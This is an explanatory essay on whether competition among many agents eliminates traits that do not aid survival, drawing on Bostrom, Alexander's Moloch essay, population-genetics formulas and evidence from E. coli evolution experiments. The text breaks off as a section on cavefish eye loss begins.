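# Does Competition Remove Traits That Do Not Aid Survival or Power in Large Populations of Agents?

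## What is being claimed, and what counts as a non-instrumental trait?

In natural selection, types of agent that leave more descendants come to make up more of a population. Several writers on the long-run future conclude that when very many agents compete, any trait that does not help an agent survive, multiply or gain power will eventually disappear, because agents without it will crowd out those that keep it. On this view, altruism, play, art and perhaps even consciousness would disappear. The agents may be animals, people, firms, states or computer programs, so the argument draws on evolutionary biology, game theory and economics.

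The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, both set out versions of it. Neither numbers his premises, but the reasoning they share runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents differ from one another in their traits.
2. Agents pass their traits on, by having offspring, copying themselves or attracting imitators.
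3. Some traits use up time, energy or money without raising their bearers' fitness.
4. Agents without those traits therefore multiply faster than agents with them.
5. Given enough time and enough competitors, the traits vanish.

Fitness here means the rate at which a type of agent leaves copies, descendants or imitators, or gains resources, compared with other types. It does not measure health or merit. A selection pressure is a systematic difference in fitness between agents with a trait and agents without it. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the size of that difference, so an *s* of 0.001 means a difference of 0.1% per generation. A non-instrumental trait is one that does not raise its bearer's fitness.

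Most of this is ordinary biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and fitness is heritable. These conditions do not mention genes, so people have tried to extend them to habits and ideas, though philosophers still dispute how far the extension works. Inexact copying does not in itself prevent selection, which requires only that offspring resemble their parents.

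Step 5 is less secure because it does not follow from the other four. Suppose each of two types does better when it is the rarer one. This is a case of frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Whichever type becomes scarce recovers, so the population settles into a stable mixture of the two, even though it meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Darwin used his own theory to explain a similar lasting mixture in plant species that keep two or three forms of flower, which he thought encouraged crossing between plants. Step 5 therefore requires the further assumption that the leaner agents keep their advantage however common they become.

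### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and reason. He set sudden catastrophes aside and asked whether a future full of complex, capable agents might still contain nothing of value.

Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with uploads, which are software emulations of scanned human brains. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience then advances until engineers can detach single mental faculties, or modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules built to a common standard cooperate better and earn more. Competitive uploads begin to outsource their arithmetic, then their language, and finally their decisions about their own lives. An upload that prefers to do its own thinking, as some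 people prefer to knit their own cardigans, falls behind. The result may be a rich and intricate society with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom concedes that roughly human-sized bundles of abilities might be most efficient, since a mathematics module may work only with a language module fitted to it, but he sees no good reason to be confident of that.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the agents may well stay conscious, but they lose the activities that humans enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art and dancing. The dispositions behind these activities helped our ancestors to reproduce, and Bostrom asks why they should go on helping. The fittest way of life in future might be repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they stay conscious and pursue interests for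 their own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, whose every disposition serves their own multiplication or power.

Most people today do not try to maximise their number of offspring, and Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium in which human preferences do not fit present conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. Human reproduction is also slow, which has let the economy outgrow the population for two centuries. Uploads could copy themselves immediately and double their numbers in days or less, and average income would then fall towards subsistence.

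Bostrom did not predict any of this. He saw no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution tends this way by default, and he aimed to shake confidence in the cheerful view. He also doubted that costly display would rescue play or consciousness, and he proposed global coordination as the remedy. Both worries reappear in his later book *Superintelligence*, where, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 18*, artificial minds may lose consciousness if it does not help them earn wages, and may outsource many parts of their thinking.

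### Alexander's rats

Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for systems that everyone inside them may hate and no one can change alone. In his clearest case, a few rats arrive on an island, find plenty of food, and spend their days eating and making art. Each has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members starve. Its share of the population grows each generation until no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. A sect that limited how many children its members had, or rationed the island's nuts, would also die out.

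Alexander draws a general rule from this and some other cases. Whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, those who do so prosper and the rest must follow or disappear. Once all have made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, and the thing they valued is gone. He lists four reasons why this has not yet happened to everything people value: spare resources, physical limits on how hard living bodies can work, the need of firms and politicians to please customers and voters, and coordination.

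His examples involve two different processes. On the island, rats that make art die and other rats replace them. In another example, a garment manufacturer would like to pay his workers more but keeps wages low because cheaper rivals would otherwise bankrupt him. Here the same agent survives and adjusts its conduct. Bostrom also allows for this second process, since powers that foresee defeat may cut back their eudaemonic activities before any rival overruns them. Replacement depends on inheritance, while adjustment requires only that agents notice their incentives. Adjustment can also leave the old preference in place, suppressed but able to return if competition eases.

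Replacement depends heavily on inheritance, because a way of life that produces many children can still fail to spread if those children do not adopt it. Alexander himself raises the case of Quiverfull, a movement of Christians who believe that God wants them to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that a group making up 2 percent of the population, with eight children per family against two elsewhere, would be half the population within three generations. They also admit that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults.

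### Four kinds of apparently useless trait

Step 3 is about traits that use resources without raising fitness. Traits that look useless are a broader group, and the argument applies more strongly to some of them than to others.

A costly trait lowers its bearer's fitness. Altruism is the standard example, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines it, it means behaviour that benefits others at a cost to the actor, with both measured in expected offspring. Intentions do not matter, so an insect can be an altruist. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, and the call draws attention to the caller. A monkey that keeps quiet runs less risk and still benefits from the calls of others. Other things being equal, silent monkeys should leave more young, and the calling should die out. Here all the premises apply. (That vervets do still call shows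 that other things are often not equal.)

A neutral trait leaves fitness unchanged. Biologists writing in 1921 gave the example of the shape and arrangement of the small hairs on some cereal seeds, which they argued could not possibly be useful. Selection does not act on such a trait, but its frequency can change through drift, the effect of chance on the share of each type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* explains drift with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws a large sample will get nearly the same mix of colours as the urn holds, while a small sample may have a quite different mix. If the drawing is repeated over many generations, one colour may be lost or may reach fixation, which means that every member of the population has it. A neutral trait can therefore disappear or spread to the whole population without competition causing either outcome.

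By-product traits persist because they are tied to something else that does raise fitness. Biologists often call them spandrels, after the triangular spaces between the arches under the dome of Saint Mark's in Venice. As *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism* recounts, Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin pointed out that these spaces look made for the artwork in them, but such a dome can't be built without them. The human chin is a common example, though it is probably part by-product and part adaptation. *Is the human chin a spandrel?* compared skulls and jaws across humans and other apes, examining nine traits of the chin region. Three were under significant direct selection, and the other six showed either no selection or only indirect selection.

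Competition can remove a by-product only if some agent has the useful part without the useless one. If the two cannot be separated, step 1 fails because the variation that selection needs does not exist. For example, if the most efficient way of thinking also produces consciousness, competition will not remove consciousness as long as that link holds. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, the link breaks because minds come in modules, so someone can buy the function without the experience.

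Finally, some traits look useless but are useful. The peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, but only a fit bird can sustain one, so peahens that prefer such tails get healthier mates. Bostrom allows that human dancing, joking and poetry may likewise signal qualities that others cannot easily observe. Such traits are instrumental, and selection may well strengthen them.

The argument applies directly only to traits that put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. Other traits may not stay exempt, because a change in conditions can turn a harmless or useful trait into a disadvantage. Making art did not disadvantage the rats while the island was half empty, but it did once the island filled up. Similarly, a tail that helps an animal attract mates would only be a burden in a population that reproduces by copying.

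### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways of being "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources to fitness-maximisers and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth keeps shrinking.

Biologists have a matching pair of concepts. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, distinguish absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, from relative fitness, which governs a type's share of the next generation. The share follows a simple rule:

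next share = present share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness in the population)

The table below starts with 900 eudaemonic agents, whose number grows by 2 percent a year, and 100 fitness-maximisers, whose number grows by 5 percent. The middle columns assume there is room for both groups to grow. In the last column, the total stays at 1,000 and only the shares can change.

| Year | Eudaemonic agents, with room to grow | All agents, with room to grow | Eudaemonic share | Eudaemonic agents, total fixed at 1,000 |
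|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| 100 | 6,520 | 19,670 | 33% | 331 |
| 200 | about 47,200 | about 1.8 million | 2.7% | 27 |
| 300 | about 342,000 | about 228 million | 0.15% | 1 or 2 |

The eudaemonic agents' share of the population falls along the same path in both cases. If the population has room to grow, there are 380 times as many of them after three centuries as at the start, but if its total size is fixed, they are almost extinct by then. Relative fitness is the same in both cases, which is why *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* ties questions about extinction to absolute fitness.

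Bostrom regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because fitness-maximisers would use space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. His objection is to the lost opportunity, and someone who cares mainly about how many good lives there are might disagree if that number is growing. Only the first outcome removes a trait in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Numbers, group size and scarcity

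Discussions of competition among "large populations" tend to run together three quantities that can vary separately.

One is the number of agents in the whole population. As with the urn, chance matters less when the numbers are larger, so a small difference in fitness has a more predictable effect. But size alone does not make a trait a disadvantage, and some of the traps in Alexander's essay can arise among only a few agents. His first example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

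Group size, the number of agents that take part in one interaction, is separate from population size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a large population whose members meet only in pairs. When two altruists meet, each gets 11 units of fitness, and when two selfish agents meet, each gets 5. In a mixed pair, the selfish agent gets 20 and the altruist gets 0. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish agents 12.5, so altruism declines. If every agent meets only its own type, altruists get 11 and selfish agents 5, so altruism increases instead. The two cases differ in assortment, the tendency of agents to interact with their own type more often than they would by chance, and population size does not enter the calculation in either case.

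Scarcity depends on how many agents there are relative to the resources they live on, so a thousand rats on a full island are worse off than a million on an empty continent. As the table shows, plentiful resources do not stop a disadvantageous trait from losing its share of the population, but they can keep its bearers alive while that share falls. Bostrom argues that even colonists spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to roughly the square of the time elapsed, whereas unrestricted copying multiplies agents exponentially, so any surplus would be temporary unless something limited the copying.

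## How does population size change the fate of a slightly costly trait?

Suppose every agent in a population has a trait that lowers its fitness by 0.1% per generation (*s* = 0.001). A mutant then appears without the trait, perhaps because of a copying error. On average, such mutants leave 1,001 descendants for every 1,000 left by the same number of ordinary agents. Whether the mutant's line takes over depends on both luck and this small advantage, and population size changes how much each matters.

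### The decline when chance plays no part

In a very large population, luck averages out, and the replicator equation describes how each type's share changes. It is the continuous version of the share rule in the previous section, in which a type's share grows in proportion to the gap between its fitness and the population's average fitness.

Let *x* be the share of agents without the trait, *f*₁ their fitness, and *f*₂ the fitness of agents that have it, with fitness expressed as a growth rate per generation. Average fitness is then *x f*₁ + (1 − *x*) *f*₂. Subtracting this average from *f*₁ leaves (1 − *x*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂), and multiplying by the present share gives the equation for two types:

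rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂) = *s x*(1 − *x*)

With altruism and similar traits, *f*₁ and *f*₂ themselves change as *x* changes. Here they stay constant, so *s* does too.

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes the change slow when the trait is very rare or very common. The share of agents without the trait rises by 0.025 percentage points per generation when it is 50%, but by only about 0.001 points when it is 1%.

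The ratio between the two types shifts by a constant 0.1% every generation. For the trait to fall from 99% of the population to 1%, the ratio has to go from 99:1 to 1:99, a change by a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, and dividing that by 0.001 gives about 9,200 generations.

The decline takes 9,200 generations whether there are a million agents or a trillion, because the calculation doesn't include population size. Only *s* affects the time. A trait with an *s* of 1% disappears about ten times faster, and one with an *s* of one millionth takes about 9.2 million generations. For bacteria that divide every hour, 9,200 generations is just over a year, and for humans it is about 230,000 years. If Bostrom's uploads copied themselves once a day, it would be 25 years.

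### The chance that a single mutant takes over

The replicator equation treats a trait's share of the population as a smooth quantity, but a lone mutant is one agent that may leave no offspring. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains that drift can easily eliminate a mutation while it is rare, and that a deterministic equation describes its rise well only after it has become common enough.

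The geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated the probability that a single mutant's descendants will eventually make up the whole population. If the mutant has no advantage or disadvantage, this probability is 1/*N*, because each of the *N* agents alive now is equally likely to be the ancestor of the entire future population.

If the mutants have an advantage *s*, selection raises their share *x* by *s x*(1 − *x*) on average in each generation, and chance scatters the actual share around its expected value with a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/*N*. Both expressions contain *x*(1 − *x*), so their ratio is the same whether the mutants are rare or common. This keeps the average of e^(−2*Nsx*) constant, since selection lowers it by as much as random scatter raises it.

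The quantity therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, in which the average final holding equals the opening one. A single mutant has a share of 1/*N*, so the quantity starts at e^(−2*s*). It ends at 1 if the mutant line dies out and at e^(−2*Ns*) if the line takes over. With *P* as the probability of takeover:

e^(−2*s*) = (1 − *P*) × 1 + *P* × e^(−2*Ns*)

Solving for *P* gives Kimura's formula for a haploid population, one whose members carry a single copy of each gene:

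*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

The table applies the formula to the trait with a 0.1% disadvantage. The last column covers the reverse case, in which one agent regains the trait after everyone has lost it.

| Population size *N* | *N* × *s* | Neutral mutant takes over | Mutant without the trait takes over | Mutant that regains the trait takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 | 0.0090 |
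| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 4 in a trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0020 | effectively zero |

In a population of 100, losing the costly trait barely improves a mutant's chance of taking over, which is 0.0110 compared with 0.0100 for a neutral mutant. An agent that regains the trait has nearly the same chance. In a population of a million, a mutant without the trait is about 2,000 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and an agent that regains the trait has virtually no chance of taking over.

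As a rule of thumb from the formula, when *N* times *s* is well below 1, drift governs and the result is close to 1/*N*. When the product is well above 1, selection governs, and an advantageous mutant's chance settles at about 2*s* however large the population becomes. *Splendor and misery of adaptation, or the importance of neutral null* makes the stronger claim that selection fixes or eliminates a mutation deterministically once the product is far above 1. That is right for harmful mutations and for advantageous ones that are already common. A lone advantageous mutant is still unlikely to spread to the whole population, and the one in the table fails 499 times out of 500 even among a million agents.

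Large populations make up for these failures by producing more mutants. Suppose that one birth in 100,000 loses the trait. A million agents would produce ten mutants without it per generation, and a mutant whose descendants would take over would arise about every 50 generations. Among a hundred agents, one would arise about every 91,000 generations. A larger population therefore makes the decline start sooner and the outcome more certain, but the trait takes just as long to fall from 99% to 1%.

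### Recurring errors and near-perfect copying

Takeover need not remove the trait for good, because copying errors may keep recreating it. Let *u* be the proportion of births in which an agent without the trait produces one with it. While the trait is rare, errors add a share of about *u* per generation and selection removes a fraction *s* of the agents that have it. The share stops changing when the two amounts match:

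share with the trait = *u* ÷ *s*

Biologists call this mutation-selection balance. With an error rate *u* of 0.00001 and a selective disadvantage *s* of 0.001, the trait settles at 1% of the population. Among a million agents, about 10,000 would have it at any time, even though each new line of bearers tends to dwindle. The formula works only while *u* is much smaller than *s*. If *u* is as large as *s*, the trait can stay common even though selection acts against it.

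More accurate copying reduces the share of agents that still have the trait. If an error occurs in only one birth in a trillion, that share falls to one in a billion, and a population of a million will usually contain no agents with the trait.

But the same accuracy also protects a trait that every agent still has. With errors that rare in both directions, a million agents produce a mutant without the trait about once in a million generations, and only one such mutant in 500 takes over, so the decline would take about 500 million generations to start. Near-perfect copying thus preserves a population's initial traits, useful or not, because it removes the variation that selection needs. Deliberate redesign can supply that variation, as it does among Bostrom's uploads, whose engineers exchange whole modules. It could also restore a lost trait without a copying error.

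Because of drift, small populations do not settle at *u* ÷ *s*. *Cancer Evolution* gives a formula for the long-run distribution of the trait's share in a standard model of mutation, selection and drift. When errors are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends nearly all its time with either everyone or no one having the trait. The formula implies that it spends e^(2*Ns*) times as long without the trait as with it. In our example, a population of 100 would have the costly trait about 45% of the time, and a population of 1,000 about 12% of the time.

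In practice, errors are seldom equally likely in both directions, because a complicated trait is easier to break than to build. A trait can therefore decay even if it does not reduce fitness. If one birth in 100,000 breaks a neutral trait and nothing repairs it, the trait falls from 99% to 1% of a large population in about 460,000 generations. This decay requires no competition, but it takes 50 times as long as the decline of a trait that reduces fitness by 0.1%.

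### Nearly neutral mutations and the drift barrier

In 1973, the geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed what biologists now call the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that many mutations are very slightly harmful. Such a mutation may spread by chance in a small population, as a neutral one would, but selection removes it from a large population. Large populations should therefore accumulate fewer slightly harmful changes, and their molecules should evolve more slowly.

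The theory uses the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one. It is usually smaller than the head count. Selection cannot reliably remove a trait that reduces fitness by less than about 1/*N*ₑ, or reliably preserve one that increases fitness by less than that. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch calls this threshold the drift barrier.

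The barrier varies widely among living things. *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation between metabolic costs* (Ilker and Hinczewski, 2018) gives effective population sizes of up to 1 to 10 billion in many bacteria, 1 million to 100 million in single-celled organisms with a nucleus, about 1 million in invertebrates and about 10,000 in vertebrates. A cost of 0.1% is above the barrier in all of these groups. A cost of 0.001% is above it in a typical invertebrate but below it in a typical vertebrate.

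A larger population would bring even smaller costs above the barrier, but selection would act on them very slowly. With an effective size of a trillion, a cost of one part in 10 billion gives an *N*ₑ × *s* of 100, so selection would outweigh drift. The trait would still take 92 billion generations to fall from 99% to 1%, or about 250 million years at one generation a day.

Lynch's best-known use of the barrier concerns mutation rates. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA. Each further improvement prevents fewer harmful mutations than the last, until the remaining benefit falls below 1/*N*ₑ and progress stops. Sex reduces this benefit because it reshuffles the chromosomes, which soon separates a gene variant that causes extra errors from most of those errors. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*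 reports Lynch's estimate that the variant's disadvantage therefore roughly equals the harm from a single generation's extra mutations.

This hypothesis predicts higher mutation rates in species with smaller effective populations, and the broad pattern agrees. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, rates per DNA letter differ by two to three orders of magnitude between vertebrates and single-celled organisms with a nucleus. The hypothesis less clearly explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, whose effective population sizes vary much less. In an experiment described in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, researchers deleted a DNA repair system from asexual populations, and some of the populations quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means. This supports one part of the hypothesis, that accuracy can improve when selection for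 it is strong enough.

The absolute level of mutation is harder to explain by drift. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* compared observed mutation rates with estimated drift barriers in a range of species. The observed rate was higher in every species, often by one to several orders of magnitude, and in baker's yeast it was more than 3,000 times the barrier. If drift alone had stopped selection from lowering the rate further, the two figures should have been close. The paper argues that selection keeps the rate up. The barrier may well mark how far selection could push a trait without predicting that selection will push it that far.

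### What a useless gene costs

Genes offer a more direct test, because biologists can calculate how much energy a useless one would use. In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) measured this energy in ATP, the molecule that powers most of the work in a cell. A cell must copy a gene's DNA. If the gene is active, the cell must also make RNA from it and usually protein from the RNA. Lynch and Marinov estimated the ATP needed for all three steps and compared it with the total the cell uses over its lifetime.

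The fraction by which a trait raises the energy needed to reproduce approximates the size of its selection coefficient, *s*. A cell that needs 0.1% more energy to reproduce takes about 0.1% longer to do so, and so leaves fewer descendants than its rivals in the same period. Ilker and Hinczewski tested this approximation against a general model of growth. The approximation was within 15% of the model's exact values for single-celled organisms and within an order of magnitude for multicellular ones.

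*The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter, uses Lynch and Marinov's method to calculate the cost of extra DNA that does nothing. The table shows its figures for an insertion of 1,000 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA), about the length of a bacterial gene.

| | Bacterium | Yeast-like cell | Cell of a multicellular organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell volume, in cubic micrometres | 1 | 100 | 2,500 |
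| Cost of copying the insertion, as a fraction of the cell's energy budget | 3 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Typical effective population size | 100 million | 1 million to 100 million | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Drift barrier | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |

In the bacterium, the cost is 300 times the barrier, so selection should remove the insertion. In the multicellular organism, the cost is at most a hundredth of the barrier, and even an insertion of 100,000 base pairs would use only about a millionth of the cell's budget.

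Each base pair takes more energy in the multicellular organism, about 580 ATP against 100 in the bacterium, because the cell holds two copies of its DNA and wraps them around proteins. But the cell's total energy budget is about 2,500 times as large, so each base pair takes up a smaller fraction of it. Larger organisms also tend to have smaller effective populations, which raises the barrier. Together, these differences help explain why bacteria have compact genomes while those of plants and animals often consist mostly of DNA that codes for no protein.

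Making protein takes far more energy than copying DNA. For an average gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the protein takes about 30 million ATP and the DNA about 100,000. The protein alone uses about 0.1% of the cell's energy budget, the same share as in our running example. Almost all *E. coli* genes use between a millionth and a thousandth of the budget in total, far above the barrier. Many genes in organisms with a nucleus use less than a millionth, and some as little as a billionth.

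Selection may also act against slightly costly traits in some multicellular organisms. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, report that the accidental duplication of any gene in yeast is costly enough for selection to oppose it, while many genes in the worm *C. elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis* could be duplicated without opposition. Fruit flies, however, have an effective population of around a million. *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins* calculates that selection would act against the duplication of a fly gene whose product makes up one part in 100,000 of the animal's dry mass, if its model of microbes also holds for flies.

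Some biochemists reject the energy figures. Lynch and Marinov put the cost of making an average amino acid, the building block of proteins, at about 23.5 ATP. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* puts it at 0.28 ATP for *E. coli* growing on glucose, 84 times lower. Much of this gap comes from a disagreement about whether to count the energy that a cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials instead of building with them. Lynch counts this energy, which makes up about 24 of the 30 ATP per amino acid in the 2022 chapter.

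The 84-fold gap matters much less for selection than its size suggests. The critics' figures also imply a smaller total energy budget for the cell, about 6 billion ATP instead of 30 billion, and the critics agree that linking each amino acid into a protein takes another 4 ATP. With these numbers, the share of the budget that a protein uses falls by only about a third, which leaves bacterial genes far above the barrier.

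The critics' objection is stronger for animals. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* criticizes Lynch and Marinov for using the same energy cost whether an organism makes its amino acids or eats them. The chapter answers that an animal could have burned the amino acids it eats, so it gives up that energy when it uses them as building material.

A useless trait may also do more harm than its energy use suggests. Schavemaker and Lynch describe an experiment in which researchers made *E. coli* produce the proteins for digesting lactose when there was no lactose to digest. Growth slowed by more than a simple proportional model predicted, perhaps because the surplus proteins interfered with other parts of the cell. The energy figures are therefore best read as a baseline.

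### Where the simple model fails

Kimura's formula in its simplest form sets the effective population size equal to the number of individuals. Schavemaker and Lynch note that the effective size is generally far smaller. Humans number about eight billion, but our effective size over evolutionary history was around 10,000.

One reason is that the long-run effective size is close to the harmonic mean of the sizes in successive generations, an average dominated by small values. A population that numbers a million for nine generations and falls to 1,000 in the tenth has an effective size of only about 9,900. Unequal reproduction also lowers the effective size. If a million agents are all copies of a few originals, which traits the million have depends on the luck of those few.

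A smaller effective size also reduces an advantageous mutant's chance of taking over. According to *The Effect of Post-Reproductive Lifespan on the Fixation Probability of Beneficial Mutations*, that chance is roughly proportional to *s* × *N*ₑ ÷ *N*. In a population of a million with an effective size of 10,000, the chance for our mutant without the trait would fall from 0.0020 to about 0.00002. That is still 20 times the chance for a neutral mutant, so selection would still matter, but far less than if the effective size were also a million.

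A costly trait can also spread because it is linked to an improvement. Suppose half of a population has the trait that lowers growth by 0.1% per generation, and one of these agents acquires an unrelated improvement that raises growth by 1%. If agents copy themselves whole, that agent's descendants outgrow the agents without the trait by 0.9% per generation, and the costly trait may spread to everyone along with the improvement. Sexual reproduction, or any other process that lets agents exchange parts, can separate the two. A larger population does not remove this source of luck, because it also produces more improvements that costly traits can spread with.

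The model also keeps *s* constant for thousands of generations. For humans, the example's 9,200 generations would last roughly 20 times as long as people have farmed. A trait that costs 0.1% in nine generations out of ten but brings an advantage of 1% in the tenth gains about 0.1% over the whole cycle and will spread, although an observer would nearly always find it to be a burden. The mutant's line may change too. *From Bad to Good*, which used Kimura's formula to predict how often harmful mutations would spread in simulated populations, cautions that the formula assumes the line doesn't change further before it takes over or dies out.

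Finally, new types survive more easily in a growing population, because almost every line of descent expands in its early generations, when it would otherwise be most likely to die out. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* quotes a formula by Otto and Whitlock for a population that grows towards a ceiling. If a population of 10,000 agents starts growing at 2% per generation towards a ceiling of 10 million, the formula gives our mutant a 4.1% chance of taking over, about 20 times its chance in a population of constant size.

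In a growing population, the number of agents with the costly trait can also keep rising while their share falls, as with the eudaemonic agents in the earlier table. If the trait lowers fitness by 0.1%, the whole population needs to grow by only slightly more than 0.1% per generation for this to happen.

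## Which useless traits do real organisms lose, and which do they keep?

In theory, a large population should lose even a slightly harmful trait, while a harmless trait should decay only as fast as copying errors break it. Biologists can test this by studying organisms that have moved to places where an old ability is useless, such as fish in dark caves.

Organisms can lose an ability in several ways, so a loss does not by itself confirm the argument from competition. The ability may have been a burden, so mutants without it multiplied faster. Or a mutation may have improved something else and damaged the ability as a side effect. Selection drives the loss in both cases, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy because a single mutation helps in one setting and harms in another. The remaining possibility is mutation accumulation, in which errors build up in genes that selection no longer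 maintains.

### Bacteria with one kind of food

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, where glucose is the only food in it that the ancestor could use. Each population then grows from about 5 million cells to about 500 million, doubling six or seven times a day. The ancestor could also live on dozens of other substances that the researchers don't supply.

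Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, tested how many of these abilities had survived 20,000 generations. He put samples in plates where each well held one of 95 foods and a dye that changes colour as cells respire. After 2,000 generations, the populations as a group had become worse at using 9 of the 64 foods that gave useful readings. After 10,000 generations the number was 16, and it did not rise in the next 10,000. Cooper and Lenski published the main results in *Nature* the same year.

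Cooper attributed the losses to selection rather than random errors, because most of them came early, when the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest, and the same abilities declined in most of the populations. Random errors should have damaged different abilities in different populations, at a steady pace. Three of the populations had also developed faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. If random errors had caused the losses, these three should have lost far more than the others, but Cooper found no statistically significant difference.

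In the clearest case, all 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. In *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations*, Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001) isolated seven mutants that could not use ribose and competed each against its parent in glucose. The mutants were about 1 to 2% fitter. The team then put the missing genes back into two of them, which confirmed that the advantage came from the deletion and not from an unnoticed mutation elsewhere. These genes are also lost unusually often, in about 5 of every 100,000 cell divisions, because a mobile piece of DNA sits next to them.

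At that rate, errors alone would have removed the ability from only about 10% of cells in 2,000 generations. With a 1.5% fitness advantage as well, the mutants should make up 97% of a population after roughly 600 generations. They had taken over seven of the populations by generation 500, and Cooper suggests that some of them also carried unrelated mutations with much larger benefits. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* reports that the same deletion has appeared in other experiments with *E. coli* on glucose.

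Ribose turned out to be less typical than it had seemed. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) returned to the same populations, by then with samples from 50,000 generations, and measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food. Their results disagreed with the dye test, which indicated that the bacteria had become worse at using glucose when they had plainly improved on it. Even after Leiby and Marx excluded cases where cells respired without growing or grew without respiring, the dye readings accounted for only 18% of the variation in growth rates.

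The table counts each strain and food combination once, by whether the strain grew faster or slower than its ancestor on that food. Leiby and Marx give the totals and one group's figures at each date, and the other group's figures are the difference between them.

| Strains | Generation | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 |
| Raised mutation rate | 20,000 | 47 | 41 |
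| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| Raised mutation rate | 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

Most of the foods were ones on which the dye test had shown losses, which should have made losses easier to find. Even so, after 50,000 generations on glucose, strains with normal mutation rates had improved more often than they had declined, but five of the seven mutator strains had become worse on nearly every food other than glucose.

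Many of the mutators' losses seem to come from random mutations that damaged their proteins. Such mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins work better at lower temperatures. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators regained 35 of the 61 abilities they had lost completely, while the other strains regained only 6 of 23.

Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepted that growth rates were the better measure and that both selection and accumulated errors had shaped what the bacteria could eat. The revised evidence fits the theory better than the original finding did. The ability to use ribose reduced fitness by about 1 to 2%, ten to twenty times the 0.1% in the previous section's example, and the bacteria lost it almost at once. Abilities that reduced fitness little or not at all lasted until errors broke them. The time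 this takes is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a hundredfold rise in errors shortens it from three million generations to 30,000.

Some of the seemingly useless abilities may have been useful. *E. coli* excretes acetate as it grows on glucose, and growth on acetate was the most consistent improvement at 20,000 generations. An observer who knew only what was put into the flask would have thought the ability to use acetate was useless.

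### Why cavefish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small fish that lives in rivers and caves. River fish have eyes, while cave fish have only remnants of them. The two forms can still interbreed, which lets biologists trace the genes involved in eye loss.

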